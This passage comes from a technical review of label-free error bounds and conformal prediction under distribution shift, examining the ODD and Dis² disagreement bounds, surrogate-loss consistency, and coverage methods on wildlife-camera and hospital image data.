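To justify this, ODD needs an assumption that Dis² does not, that the classifier's mistakes within the overlap make up no larger a share of the target than of the source. Mishra and Liu reason that a classifier trained on target labels would have had similar support in this region, so there is no reason to expect more mistakes there. But the share also depends on how common each input is. In the example, mistakes on dark patches make up 15% of the source and 21% of the target because the target has more dark patches, so the assumption fails even though every label has kept its meaning. ODD also needs the original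 Dis² assumption about the critic, restricted to inputs outside the overlap.

Mishra and Liu tested the new assumption on 4,000 small synthetic two-category datasets, each with two clouds of points in a plane, a wavy boundary between the categories, and a randomly chosen amount of overlap. The difference in mistakes within the overlap stayed close to zero, which supports the assumption. As the overlap grew, the Dis² critics began to disagree with the classifier even on source points, while the ODD critics did not, and the ODD bound became increasingly tighter than the Dis² bound. For any one critic, leaving out the overlap changed the discrepancy by less than 0.01%, so the gain came from finding a different critic. The real benchmarks are a harder test because the true densities are unknown. The domain classifiers got about 71% of held-out examples right, and their probabilities were off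 by about 15 points on average.

### ODD on the image benchmarks

Mishra and Liu tested ODD on the 30 image shifts from Rosenfeld and Garg and on one text shift. They report 91 results for ordinary training and 60 for domain-adversarial training, all at δ = 0.01. The average miss is again how far a method's estimate fell below the true error, averaged over the cases where it was invalid.

| Method | Mean gap, ordinary | Valid, ordinary | Average miss, ordinary | Mean gap, adversarial | Valid, adversarial | Average miss, adversarial |
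|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dis², logits | 0.153 | 98.9% | 0.017 | 0.088 | 75.0% | 0.050 |
| ODD, logits | 0.119 | 93.4% | 0.029 | 0.074 | 73.3% | 0.074 |
| Dis², features | 0.284 | 100% | none | 0.189 | 100% | none |
| ODD, features | 0.254 | 98.9% | 0.031 | 0.166 | 93.3% | 0.032 |
| Dis², logits, no sampling term | 0.100 | 68.1% | 0.078 | 0.094 | 28.3% | 0.096 |
| ODD, logits, no sampling term | 0.094 | 49.5% | 0.080 | 0.101 | 20.0% | 0.108 |

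ODD makes the bound on logits about 3.5 percentage points tighter. A user who accepts at most 20% error would approve classifiers with a true error of up to 8% using a bound with ODD's average gap, compared with 5% for Dis². The improvement is concentrated on shifts where the classifier was accurate, which Mishra and Liu attribute to greater overlap.

ODD also compares well with other methods that give up some safety for tightness. At about the same validity rate, the confidence estimators with a fixed margin had mean gaps of 0.14 to 0.15. When they failed, they missed by 6 to 9 points, compared with about 3 for ODD.

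Domain-adversarial training hurts ODD more than Dis², as Mishra and Liu expected. When source and target features look alike, the domain classifier finds a lot of overlap, and ODD discounts most of the disagreement, even on examples the classifier gets wrong. With features, Dis² was valid on all 60 results, while ODD failed on four.

For the added text shift, Mishra and Liu split the CivilComments data, using comments that mention Black identity as the target and all others as the source. They balanced the toxic and non-toxic comments and trained a linear classifier on numerical representations from BERT, an older language model. The classifier was wrong on about 25% of source comments and 35% of target comments. Dis² bounded the target error at about 42% and ODD at about 37%, so both bounds were valid, and ODD's was about two points above the true error.

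ODD's bound seems to have held here only because of its sampling term. The validation set had about 4,500 comments in each category, and if the bound was computed from 9,000 comments on each side, the term was about 3.6 points. Without that term, ODD would have given about 33%, below the true error, and Dis² about 38%.

The image results show the same pattern. Without the sampling term, ODD on logits was too low in 46 of 91 cases, by 8 points on average, so it was effectively an estimate rather than a bound. Most of the target sets have at least 500 images, for which the noise in a disagreement rate is only about 2 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of these misses. On many shifts, the discounted critic probably disagreed with the classifier less than the true labels did, and the sampling term made up the difference.

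### Six failures where the theorem allows one

ODD's bound failed on 6 of 91 results, or 6.6%, although the theorem limits the chance of failure on each to 1%. Mishra and Liu describe ODD, which had a validity rate of 93.4%, as reliable.

If the assumptions held everywhere and the results were independent, we would expect 0.91 failures. The chance of six or more would be

1 − Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(91, k) · 0.01ᵏ · 0.99⁹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0003

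or about 1 in 3,000. The real chance would be smaller still, because Hoeffding's inequality is cautious and a bound with δ = 0.01 normally fails less than 1% of the time.

As in the original study, however, each image shift appears three times, so the results are not independent. In the extreme case where the three always fail together, six failures amount to two failed shifts out of 30, which has a probability of about 4%. If the results can depend on each other in any way, we can rely only on the expected number of failures, 0.91, which limits the probability of six or more to at most 0.91/6, or about 15%.

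So the count alone is strong evidence against the assumptions only if the results are close to independent. The paper's text also gives slightly different numbers, with 89 of 94 predictions valid for both methods. That would leave ODD with at most four failures, and the chance of that many under independence is about 1.5%. Still, given both the count and the misses without the sampling term, the more likely explanation is that at least one of ODD's assumptions fails on some of these shifts.

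Mishra and Liu partly acknowledge this. They say that ODD "marginally overshoots" the allowed failure rate for a small range of δ, and suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap. They add that the failure rate stays within the limit for most values of δ, but no hospital would choose most values of δ, and a bound that is allowed to fail half the time meets its limit easily. The range where ODD overshoots includes δ = 0.01, the value that they and Rosenfeld and Garg use for their main results.

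### How training can miss the worst critic

Each example counts as 0 for agreement or 1 for disagreement, and gradient descent cannot train a network on a function that jumps between these values. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if minimising it perfectly, with unlimited data and no restriction on the type of critic, also gives the critic with the largest true discrepancy. Marchant and colleagues show that the Dis² surrogate is not Bayes consistent whenever there are more than two categories.

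Their proof first rewrites the discrepancy so that each input can be considered separately. If the critic disagrees with the classifier on an input x, the discrepancy changes by T(x) − S(x), the input's probability in the target minus its probability in the source. The worst critic therefore disagrees with the classifier on inputs that are more common in the target and agrees on inputs that are more common in the source. Any sound loss must switch from disagreement to agreement where the two probabilities are equal.

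The Dis² loss switches too early. Consider a critic that gives all K categories the same score. The agreement loss pulls it towards the classifier's label with a force of (K − 1)/K, because the label competes with K − 1 others. The disagreement loss compares the label's score with the average of the rest, as if there were a single competitor, and pushes away with a force of only ½. The critic starts to agree once S(x) · (K − 1)/K exceeds T(x)/2, which means

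S(x)/T(x) > K / (2K − 2)

With two categories, the critic correctly switches from disagreeing with the classifier to agreeing with it at a source-to-target ratio of 1. With ten categories it switches at 0.56, and with the 62 categories of the satellite images at about 0.51. If an input appears 8 times in the source for every 10 times in the target, disagreeing on it would add 2 to the discrepancy, but a critic trained on ten categories agrees and adds nothing. A loss that Ginsberg and colleagues proposed in 2023 for detecting harmful shifts is worse, because with K categories it switches at 1/(K − 1), or 0.11 for ten categories.

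The proof uses the unscaled losses, but the Dis² objective as written in *ODD* divides the agreement loss by log K and the disagreement loss by log 2. By the same calculation, this scaling moves the switch for ten categories to about 1.8, so the critic would disagree on many inputs that are more common in the source. That also lowers the discrepancy, so the scaled loss still does not find the worst critic, though for the opposite reason.

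Given this result, the Dis² critics that disagreed on shared points in ODD's synthetic experiment were probably behaving as the worst critic does, because the Dis² loss is consistent when there are two categories. ODD therefore tightened the bound by moving away from the worst case, and the validity of its bound depends on the added assumption about mistakes in the overlap.

The replacement loss that Marchant and colleagues propose for target examples is

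−log(1 − the critic's probability for the classifier's label)

The new surrogate penalises the critic only for the probability it gives to the label it should avoid, and does not constrain how the critic spreads the rest over the other labels. It mirrors the standard agreement loss, which is minus the logarithm of that same probability. Marchant and colleagues present a proof that the new surrogate is Bayes consistent for any number of categories.

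The proof seems to have a gap when there are more than two categories, because it treats a label with a probability below one half as if it could not be the most probable. For the input that appears 8 times in the source for every 10 times in the target, the loss is lowest when the critic gives the classifier's label a probability of 44%. With two categories, the other one gets 56%, so the critic disagrees with the classifier. With three, the other two may get 28% each, so the critic still agrees with the classifier at the minimum loss, where the worst critic would disagree.

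Even a complete proof would have limited bearing on the bound. With no restriction on the critic, the largest discrepancy is the total of T(x) − S(x) over all inputs that are more common in the target. If no image appears in both source and target, that total is 1 and the bound is vacuous for every classifier. Dis² gives useful numbers only because its critic is linear, and Bayes consistency does not cover linear critics. Marchant and colleagues accept that Bayes consistency is a first step and say that guarantees for restricted critics remain out of reach for the deep networks used in practice. Experiments are needed to tell whether the new loss finds linear critics with larger discrepancies.

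### What the bound becomes with a stronger critic

Marchant and colleagues used Rosenfeld and Garg's released code to train critics with both losses on 130 combinations of shift and network. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. On domain-adversarial networks, it reduced the number of invalid bounds from 13 to 6. For small δ, however, bounds from both losses still failed more often than the theorem allows, so the assumption about the critic can still fail even with better training.

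They also tried the loss on a related task, deciding whether a shift is harmful from the unlabelled records of a few heart-disease patients, with five levels of severity. The score was the probability that the test ranks a harmful shift above ordinary data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ten patients, the score was 0.82 for the Ginsberg loss and 0.91 for the new loss. With twenty, it was 0.91 and 0.98. This is good evidence that the loss finds real disagreement, but detecting a harmful shift does not require estimating the error.

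For the error bound, a larger discrepancy has a direct cost, because every extra point of discrepancy raises the bound by a point. Marchant and colleagues list the bounds and true errors for 17 shifts on networks they trained themselves, using ordinary source-only training and critics on logits. Averaged over the 17, the results are:

| Loss used to train the critic | Valid | Mean gap | Bounds at 1 |
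|---|---|---|---|
| Ginsberg and colleagues | 12 of 17 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Dis² | 17 of 17 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Marchant and colleagues | 16 of 17 | 0.42 | 7 |

The new loss made the bound 10 points looser on average and vacuous on seven shifts instead of three. It did not make the bound more reliable, since the bound from the old loss already held on every shift. The new bound failed narrowly on one shift, giving 44.2% when the true error was 46.5%.

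The Dis² bound was about twice as loose as in the original study, where the mean gap was 0.15. Marchant and colleagues could not get the original networks and data splits, so they rebuilt them. They also dropped some datasets and added the wildlife-camera photos of iWildCam, but the gap is still 0.30 without iWildCam. The remaining difference could come from the choice of shifts, the training methods or the networks, so users can't count on a gap of 0.15.

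Four of the 17 are natural shifts. Each figure below comes from a single run, and Marchant and colleagues warn against reading much into individual pairs.

| Shift | True error | Bound, Ginsberg loss | Bound, Dis² loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat collection of CIFAR10 photos | 9.3% | 14.9% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| Satellite images, 2013–2015 | 41.5% | 51.1% | 71.2% | 88.3% |
| Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 47.1% | 55.3% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
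| Wildlife photos from new cameras | 26.5% | 82.2% | 100% | 100% |

On the wildlife photos, both the Dis² loss and the new loss gave vacuous bounds for a classifier that was right almost three quarters of the time. On the later satellite images, the new loss gave a bound only three points below the error of random guessing among 62 categories. The Ginsberg loss looks best on these four shifts, but its bounds were too low on five of the other 13, by 12 points on two of them.

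The stronger critic helped more when Marchant and colleagues deliberately altered the target. They changed a fraction of the images by amounts too small to notice easily, choosing the changes so that the classifier made more mistakes while the critic kept agreeing with it. With a quarter of the images altered, the bound failed on 6 of the 17 shifts with the Dis² loss and on 2 with the new loss. With half altered, the bound from the Dis² loss failed on more than half of the shifts. These results are relevant where someone can tamper with the inputs, but they are weak evidence about shifts such as a new scanner or a new year of satellite images, because the attack needs the true labels and access to the classifier.

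Part of the tightness reported for Dis² therefore came from critics that had not found all the available disagreement. On ordinary networks they nearly always found enough to keep the bound valid, but no theorem explains why imperfectly trained critics should do so. Improving the critic may raise the bound from 71% to 88% with no change in the classifier or the data, while discounting the overlap may lower it below the true error. Without target labels, a user cannot tell which bound is closer to the true error.

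## Conformal prediction sets on wildlife-camera images

The disagreement bound was vacuous on iWildCam's wildlife photos. Conformal prediction instead lets the user fix the error rate in advance, then adds species to its answer until that rate should hold.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction, the usual version, needs a trained classifier and a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. Suppose ecologists want 80% coverage and have nine calibration photos.

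1. For each photo, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct species. A high score means the classifier did badly on that photo.
2. They sort the scores. Say these are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95.
3. They multiply the number of photos plus one by the coverage they want, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, and take the eighth smallest score, 0.85, as the threshold.
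4. For a new photo, they list every species with a score of at most 0.85, meaning every species to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 15%.

If the classifier gives a new photo 55% for impala, 25% for gazelle and 12% for zebra, the set is impala and gazelle.

The guarantee comes from counting. If all ten photos come from the same source, the new photo's score for its true species is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when ranked with the nine old scores. In eight of those positions it is at or below the threshold, so the set contains the true species at least 80% of the time. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate.

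The guarantee therefore bounds how often the prediction set misses the true species, here at most 20% of the time. If every set contained exactly one species, this would be an ordinary bound on the classifier's error.

In conformal prediction, the user chooses the error bound, so the bound itself can't be loose. Looseness is instead measured by the size of the prediction sets, which replaces the gap between the bound and the true error. A guarantee is vacuous if only a set of all 182 iWildCam classes can meet it. For comparison, a random set of 52 of the 182 classes would include the right one 29% of the time.

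Too few calibration photos can also make the sets vacuous. With nine photos and a 95% target, the ecologists would need the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so every set would have to include every label. The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 300 photos and a 90% target, the coverage from any one calibration set typically differs from 90% by one or two percentage points.

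### Why the guarantee lapses at a new camera

The counting argument fails when the new photo comes from a different camera. If photos from that camera are harder to classify, their scores tend to be higher, and the ten positions are no longer equally likely. Suppose 35% of them have a true-species score above 0.85. The same threshold then gives 65% coverage, and the ecologists can't tell from the unlabelled photos that this is below the 80% they expect.

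A change between cameras affects coverage only through the distribution of these scores. Unlike a divergence bound, coverage is therefore unaffected by a change in vegetation that leaves the scores the same. But coverage depends on the score for the true species, which can't be computed without a label.

A simple bound that does not depend on the scores is that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between source and target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, call this distance impractical to estimate without knowing the densities. When source and target do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous, like the vacuous bounds in the earlier sections.

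### Coverage at new cameras, before and after repair

Correia and Louizos measured the loss of coverage on iWildCam. They trained a network on photos from one group of cameras, calibrated it for 90% coverage on 300 labelled photos from a second group, and tested it on 10,000 photos from a third. They also tested several repair methods, which used 300 unlabelled photos from the test cameras. The figures are averages over ten random draws.

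| Method | Coverage | Average set size, out of 182 |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, no repair | 79.6% | 24 |
| Learned importance weights | 80.3% | 26 |
| Entropy scaling | 95.2% | 80 |
| Threshold adapted to each photo | 67.7% | 110 |
| Optimal transport, extreme scores | 85.2% | 38 |
| Optimal transport, sampled scores | 88.2% | 46 |
| Calibration on 300 labelled target photos | 90.0% | 52 |

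Without correction, the miss rate was 20.4%, twice the target. The network had not been trained on photos from the calibration cameras either, so the excess misses come only from differences between two groups of new cameras. Calibrating on photos from the training cameras might well have produced a higher miss rate.

The last row used target labels, which a user would not have, and shows that this network needs sets of 52 species on average to reach 90% coverage. Most of the methods keep the classifier's ranking of species and only move the threshold, so an average below 52 indicates too little coverage. Any excess over 52 corresponds to the gap between an error bound and the true error. Entropy scaling, a heuristic from Kasa and colleagues that enlarges the sets when the classifier is uncertain about the target photos, produced sets that were on average 28 species larger than necessary.

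The adapted threshold, from Gibbs and colleagues, did worst. Its sets held 60% of all the classes and still missed the right one a third of the time, which is only slightly better than listing species at random. The method has a strong theoretical guarantee, but only for the kinds of shift that the user specifies beforehand. Correia and Louizos could not know the right kind for camera traps, so they used a general-purpose choice.

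That result is a good reason to distinguish certifying coverage from restoring it. A method certifies coverage if a theorem guarantees it under conditions that the user has grounds to believe without seeing target labels. A method restores coverage if researchers who checked the labels found that its coverage was close to the target. Only the last row of the table has a certificate, and that certificate needs target labels. Entropy scaling raised coverage above the target on the natural shift. When Correia and Louizos also changed the mix of species at random, its coverage dropped to 88.6%, just under the target, and a user would have had no warning.

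### A bound on the coverage gap from unlabelled photos

The optimal-transport rows come from a method that starts with a true bound. Correia and Louizos define the total coverage gap as the difference between source and target coverage, averaged over every intended coverage level from 0 to 100%. They bound this gap by comparing score curves, which give, for each score, the share of photos whose true species scores at or below it.

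The target curve is unknown, but the classifier does give a score to all 182 species for each target photo, and one of those scores belongs to the true species. Taking the lowest score for every photo gives a curve that can only lie on or above the true one. Taking the highest gives a curve that can only lie on or below it. The true curve has to run between the two, and this takes no assumption about the shift at all. Wherever the source curve lies above the lower curve, as it normally does, their bound simplifies to

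total coverage gap ≤ average of [ max(source curve, upper curve) − lower curve ]

where the average runs over the source scores.

Correia and Louizos also tried a narrower band, which they found more effective. Its upper curve uses the score of a species drawn from the classifier's probabilities, and its lower curve uses the score of a species drawn uniformly at random. The true curve lies between these if the classifier does no better than its confidence implies and no worse than guessing. Correia and Louizos could not guarantee this, though it held in most of the cases they looked at.

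They compared the bound with the true gap on the highest severity level of ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to ImageNet photos. They did not publish this comparison for iWildCam. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the bound from the extreme scores was 0.34 and the true gap was 0.28. With the sampled scores, the bound was 0.20 and the true gap was 0.17. Both bounds exceeded the true gap for every corruption.

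This is less tight than it looks, because the total gap can't exceed 0.5 if no scores tie. Even if the sets never contained the true label on the target data, the shortfall at each coverage level would equal the level itself, which averages 0.5 across all levels. The published bounds also leave out the allowance for sampling error. With 300 photos each from the source and target data and 95% confidence, the formula in the paper's appendix adds at least 0.17. This brings the bound from the extreme scores to about 0.51, which is vacuous because it exceeds the largest possible gap.

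With many categories, the extreme-score bound is probably vacuous even before that allowance. The least likely of 182 species gets a probability of almost zero, so the highest score for a photo is almost exactly 1, and the lower curve stays near zero until scores are almost 1. The source curve has an average height of one half over its own scores, so the formula gives about 0.5 or more, however small the shift. The published values are lower presumably because the calculation smooths the scores and reads the curves off a grid, where scores of 0.9999 and 1 look the same.

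The gap at one level can be large when the average over all levels is small, so even a tight bound on the total gap would not let a user determine the gap at 90%. Correia and Louizos derived a bound for a single level, but in preliminary experiments they found it loose and of limited practical use.

Minimizing the bound also gives a weight for each calibration photo, and conformal prediction can then use the weighted scores. On iWildCam this reduced the total gap from 0.132 to 0.084 with the extreme scores and 0.073 with the sampled ones, and produced the coverage of 85.2% and 88.2% in the table. The method needs few unlabelled photos, with no clear gain beyond 1,000. It depends more on labelled source photos, and with only 30 of those it had almost no effect.

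The theory does not guarantee that the reweighted sets reach the 90% target. On the mildest ImageNet-C corruptions, the sampled-score version reached 94.8% coverage but used 29 classes where 11 would have been enough. On the most severe ones, it reached only 84.0%, though plain conformal prediction fell to 29.8%. Correia and Louizos warn that their weights can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, and they advise checking for a shift first.

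### Sets that allow for a stated amount of shift

Another approach is to decide how much shift to tolerate and widen the sets to match. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift by two numbers. The local number, ε, is the most that an ordinary example's score may move, for example because the lens is slightly darker. The global number, ρ, is the fraction of examples that may change in any way, which might include a few mislabelled photos.

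The worst shift of this kind is easy to picture. Every score rises by ε, and then a fraction ρ of the scores jumps out of reach. The remedy follows directly:

new threshold = (score below which a share 1 − α + ρ of the calibration scores fall) + ε

Here α is the miss rate the user accepts. For 90% coverage with ρ at 2%, the user takes the 92% point of the calibration scores instead of the 90% point, and adds ε. Aolaritei and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability as the score, so adding 1 to the threshold divides the required probability by about 2.7. A cut-off of 15% becomes 5.5% with ε = 1 and 2% with ε = 2.

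This does certify coverage, apart from a small correction for sample size that the paper also works out. The theorem holds for any target within the stated distance, even one that does not overlap with the source or whose labels have changed, and it requires no importance weights. However, ρ has to be smaller than α, so a user who wants 90% coverage and suspects that a tenth of the examples could have changed arbitrarily has to include every class in the prediction set.

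On iWildCam, Aolaritei and colleagues took an existing network from the dataset's creators and calibrated it on photos that the training cameras had taken on other dates. They then measured coverage and set size on new cameras for a grid of ε values up to 2 and ρ values up to 2%. For the combinations that gave 90% coverage, the sets contained roughly 7 of the 182 classes.

The theorem certifies coverage for a given ε and ρ, but finding values that were large enough here required measuring coverage with the labels of the target photos. Without those labels, the ecologists would have had to guess. The prediction sets would miss the true species too often if the guess were too low, and include too many species if it were too high. Aolaritei and colleagues leave estimating ε and ρ from data to future work.

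The set size of 7 is also weak evidence about the method, because each pair of values only sets a threshold, and all the pairs that give 90% coverage set the same one. Calibrating directly on the labelled target photos would have given that threshold too. That network needs sets of 7 to reach 90% coverage, while the network that Correia and Louizos trained from scratch needs sets of 52. The different scores can't explain the contrast, because both rank species by probability and so lead to the same sets. Most likely one network was much better than the other, though the test photos may also have differed. If the networks explain the difference, a better classifier would shrink the sets far more than any of the repairs does.

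In their other experiments, Aolaritei and colleagues added noise to digits and ImageNet photos and changed a known share of the labels. Their sets kept the promised coverage, while the coverage of plain conformal prediction fell further as the changes grew. But because they had made the shift themselves, they could set ρ to the exact share of changed labels. The value of ε that theory suggests gave a rather loose bound, and they used a smaller one that worked in practice.

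### Weighted conformal prediction with clipped weights

If only the inputs have changed, importance weights can correct the calibration set. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, counts each calibration photo in proportion to its weight. In the example with nine photos, suppose the photo with a score of 0.95 is typical of the new camera and has weight 3, while the others have weight 1. The total weight is 11, and the eight lowest scores make up 73% of it, short of the 80% the ecologists want. The threshold therefore rises to 0.95, and the sets include every species with a probability of at least 5%.

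*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) shows that weighted conformal prediction can lose most of its coverage when a few weights are huge, even if the weights are exactly right. In the paper's example, 10% of the target distribution falls in a tiny region where source examples are very rare and scores are low. For a certain calibration set size, there is about a 1% chance that one calibration example lands in that region. That example then has more than 90% of the total weight, so its low score becomes the threshold, and coverage falls from the nominal 90% to about 10%.

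Wang and Goel cap every weight at a limit B while learning the weights, rather than afterwards. As in the weighted error bounds, capping loses some of the weight, but they estimate how much. Since true weights average 1, capped weights that average 0.975 have lost about 2.5%, and raising the coverage target from 80% to 82.5% compensates for the loss. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the capped weights are learned, but they are easier to learn than the full ones. In one of their examples, the weights have no upper limit and a cap of 10 loses exactly 2.5%. Treating every photo equally in that example would require raising the target by 25 points to 105%, which is impossible.

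A camera-trap user could hardly verify the assumptions behind the resulting certificate. It assumes covariate shift, which iWildCam probably violates, and that the true weights belong to the class of functions being fitted. If the weights don't, coverage can fall short by an amount that nobody can estimate from unlabelled data. The theorem also requires far more data than iWildCam contains. For an 80% target, it works only with an error allowance of under 4 points. With that allowance and a cap of 5, the leading term in the required number of unlabelled source photos is in the hundreds of millions, before accounting for a constant that the theorem does not specify. iWildCam has about 203,000 photos in total.

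Wang and Goel used iWildCam to test whether the method restores coverage. In each of 30 trials, they picked 20 training cameras and 20 new ones at random, learned the weights from the inputs, and measured coverage on held-out photos from the new cameras. The target was 80%. Plain conformal prediction fell significantly short on average, while unclipped weights, clipped weights and a competing method based on quantile regression all averaged close to 80%. Clipped weights gave the narrowest spread around the target, which matters because an ecologist deploys the classifier once, on one set of cameras, so good average coverage over many trials is not enough.

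Wang and Goel show these results only as curves, without giving the averages or the spread as numbers. They also don't report set sizes for iWildCam, so readers can't tell whether the sets were small enough to be useful.

Their results for unclipped weights also differ from those of Correia and Louizos, who found that learned weights changed coverage by less than a percentage point. The two teams used different networks, camera samples and methods of learning the weights. Whether reweighting works on iWildCam seems to depend on such choices, which a user can't check without target labels.

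The cap is another such choice. On iWildCam, caps of 40 and 80 led to significant undercoverage, while smaller caps kept average coverage close to 80%. Wang and Goel also predicted violent crime rates for US communities, calibrating on places with a below-median share of Black residents and testing on the rest. There, by contrast, only unclipped weights and high caps avoided severe undercoverage. Their proposed rule for choosing the cap from unlabelled data worked well on artificial data, but they did not test it on either of these datasets.

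### Calibrating on the classifier's own labels

The remaining option is to calibrate on the target itself, with the classifier's predictions standing in for the missing labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove a lower limit on the coverage that results:

target coverage ≥ (1 − α) − source loss − L · shift

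The source loss counts each mistake on the source as 1 and each correct prediction with a narrow margin as a fraction. L is how fast the classifier's margin can change as an image changes, and the shift is the average distance that the images of each category have moved. With a target coverage of 80%, a source loss of 10% and a shift term of 15%, the certified coverage is 55%.

The formula has the same components as a divergence bound and the same weakness, which is that the user has to assume the size of the shift. The shift is a distance within each category, so measuring it requires target labels. The theorem also requires the mix of categories to stay the same, so it doesn't apply to most camera traps.

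The label a classifier predicts always has the best score, so calibrating on predicted labels gives a strict threshold. Each set then contains either the predicted label or nothing, so coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. To get larger sets, Siahkali and colleagues keep the predicted label where the classifier is confident and substitute a random label where it is not. They tune the confidence cutoff on source data and call the method source-tuned calibration.

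They tested both versions on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photos (CIFAR), after adding noise and changing the images' appearance. The table gives coverage at a target of 80%, with the average set size in brackets.

| Data and noise strength | Source calibration | Classifier's labels | Source-tuned | Labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9% (0.4) | 33.4% (0.8) | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |
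| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% (0.9) | 49.5% (0.8) | 90.9% (3.8) | 79.8% (2.3) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% (0.8) | 29.1% (0.8) | 78.4% (4.8) | 80.0% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56.0% (5.0) | 26.4% (0.8) | 86.1% (24.6) | 79.7% (17.1) |

Source-tuned calibration came much closer to 80% coverage than the other two label-free methods, but it was 11 points too high on one shift and 27 points too low on another. Its guarantee is weak because the theorem ensures only that coverage is no lower than with the classifier's own labels, which is 33% on the noisiest digits.

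Siahkali and colleagues also plotted their lower limits on coverage for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The limits stayed below the simple version's measured coverage and fell with it as the noise grew, so they were valid but conservative. One curve used target labels to compute the loss. The label-free curve used estimates of L and the shift, and it has to allow for the most harmful shift of that size, although most shifts that large would do less damage.

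## Label-free guarantees on hospital data

Researchers have rarely computed a label-free error bound on hospital data and checked it against the true error. The main exception is Breitholtz and Johansson's chest X-ray experiment, in which the source data included a fifth of the target collection. Other medical studies mostly produce prediction sets, accuracy estimates, or alarms. Their results still show the conditions under which a bound would have to hold at a real hospital.

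### Prediction sets for tumour patches

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested conformal prediction on Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. They trained five networks on data from three of the hospitals and calibrated on 1,000 labelled patches from the same three. Coverage met its target on other patches from those hospitals but fell short on patches from the remaining two. It recovered once they recalibrated on 1,000 labelled patches from the new hospitals. They plot coverage as curves without giving numbers, so the size of the loss is known only roughly.

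Coverage is of limited use to a pathologist here because the task has only two categories. The networks were right on 97.6% of patches at home, so sets containing only the network's choice already meet a 90% coverage target. Targets above 97.6% require some sets to contain both "tumour" and "normal", which doesn't help the pathologist. Reaching 99% at home takes such sets for at least 1.4% of patches. Standard models were right on only 70.3% of patches at the WILDS test hospital, and a classifier with that accuracy would need them for at least 28.7% of patches to reach 99%. In practice it would need more, because it can't identify exactly which patches it gets wrong.

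Mehrtens and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical classifiers that both exactly meet a 90% coverage target. One returns a single correct label for 80% of patches, both labels for 10% and a single wrong label for 10%. The other returns both labels for 90% of patches and a single wrong label for the rest.

The recovery after recalibration may not extend to new patients, whose slides could differ from those tested. With 1,000 independent calibration patches, coverage at a 90% target would typically be within about a point of 90%. But the data come from only 50 slides, with about 20 from the two new hospitals if the slides are evenly spread. If the researchers drew the new calibration patches at random, many came from the same slides as the test patches, with the same patient and the same stain.

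*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) raises a related concern about the WILDS version of the data. The 600,000 unlabelled and 85,000 labelled patches from the test hospital come from different slides, so their distributions may differ even within that hospital. A bound computed on the unlabelled patches and scored on the labelled ones would then be subject to both the shift between hospitals and the shift between slides.

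Mehrtens and colleagues then resampled the home data to change only the mix of tumour and normal patches, and the guarantee failed again. This happens when coverage differs between categories. If the sets cover 99% of normal patches and 81% of tumour patches, overall coverage is 90% with equal numbers of each. It drops to 83% when 90% of the patches are tumour, even though each type of patch looks the same as before. A hospital that knows its tumour rate from past records can correct for this without new image labels by weighting the calibration patches to match that rate.

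On a second dataset, photographs of seven skin conditions, the researchers measured the difference between categories directly. Overall coverage was on target, but coverage was above target for ordinary moles and below it for the six other conditions, including melanoma. Calibrating each condition separately would fix this, but a 90% target needs at least nine labelled examples of each condition. For a condition that makes up 1% of images, that means labelling about 900 images. With only nine examples, coverage for that condition would still typically be off by about nine points.

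### An average over two hospitals

Labelled data from the target are enough to guarantee average coverage, but coverage can still be too low at one hospital. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) trained a tumour classifier on one Camelyon17 hospital. They calibrated on 200 to 2,000 labelled images from the target, a mixture of 90% images from that hospital and 10% from another. Every method they tried reached 90% coverage on average, but standard conformal prediction covered too few of the images on which the classifier was unreliable.

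Prediction sets can reach 90% coverage overall while missing most images from a new hospital. Suppose 90% of the images are familiar and 10% come from the new hospital. If the sets cover 97% of the familiar images, those contribute 0.9 × 97 = 87.3 points of coverage, and covering only 27% of the new hospital's images adds the remaining 2.7. Zhou and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a model has memorised the 90% of cases it saw in training and fails on all others, but still has 90% coverage.

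An ordinary error bound can also hide a high error on new images. If a classifier's error is 3% on familiar images and 30% on images from a new hospital, and the new images make up 10% of the mixture, the overall error is 5.7%. A bound of 8% would be valid and fairly tight, and a user who accepts up to 10% error would use the classifier, despite its 30% error at the new hospital. A hospital can avoid this by computing the bound on its own inputs alone, but the same problem can arise within one hospital, between scanners or groups of patients.

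Zhou and colleagues use half of the labelled sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the classifier is right about a given image. If the classifier calls a patch tumour and the audit model gives it a 60% chance of being right, the method assigns 60% to tumour and 40% to normal. They use the other half of the sample to calibrate the prediction sets. Coverage on the unreliable images improved, and the sets stayed about as small as the standard ones. Retraining the classifier on the new labels instead gave needlessly large sets.

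A second version of the method aims at a guarantee for reliable and unreliable images separately. For a target of 90%, the theorem gives

coverage in a group ≥ 90% − 1.1 × (share of all images placed in the wrong group) / (share of all images in the group)

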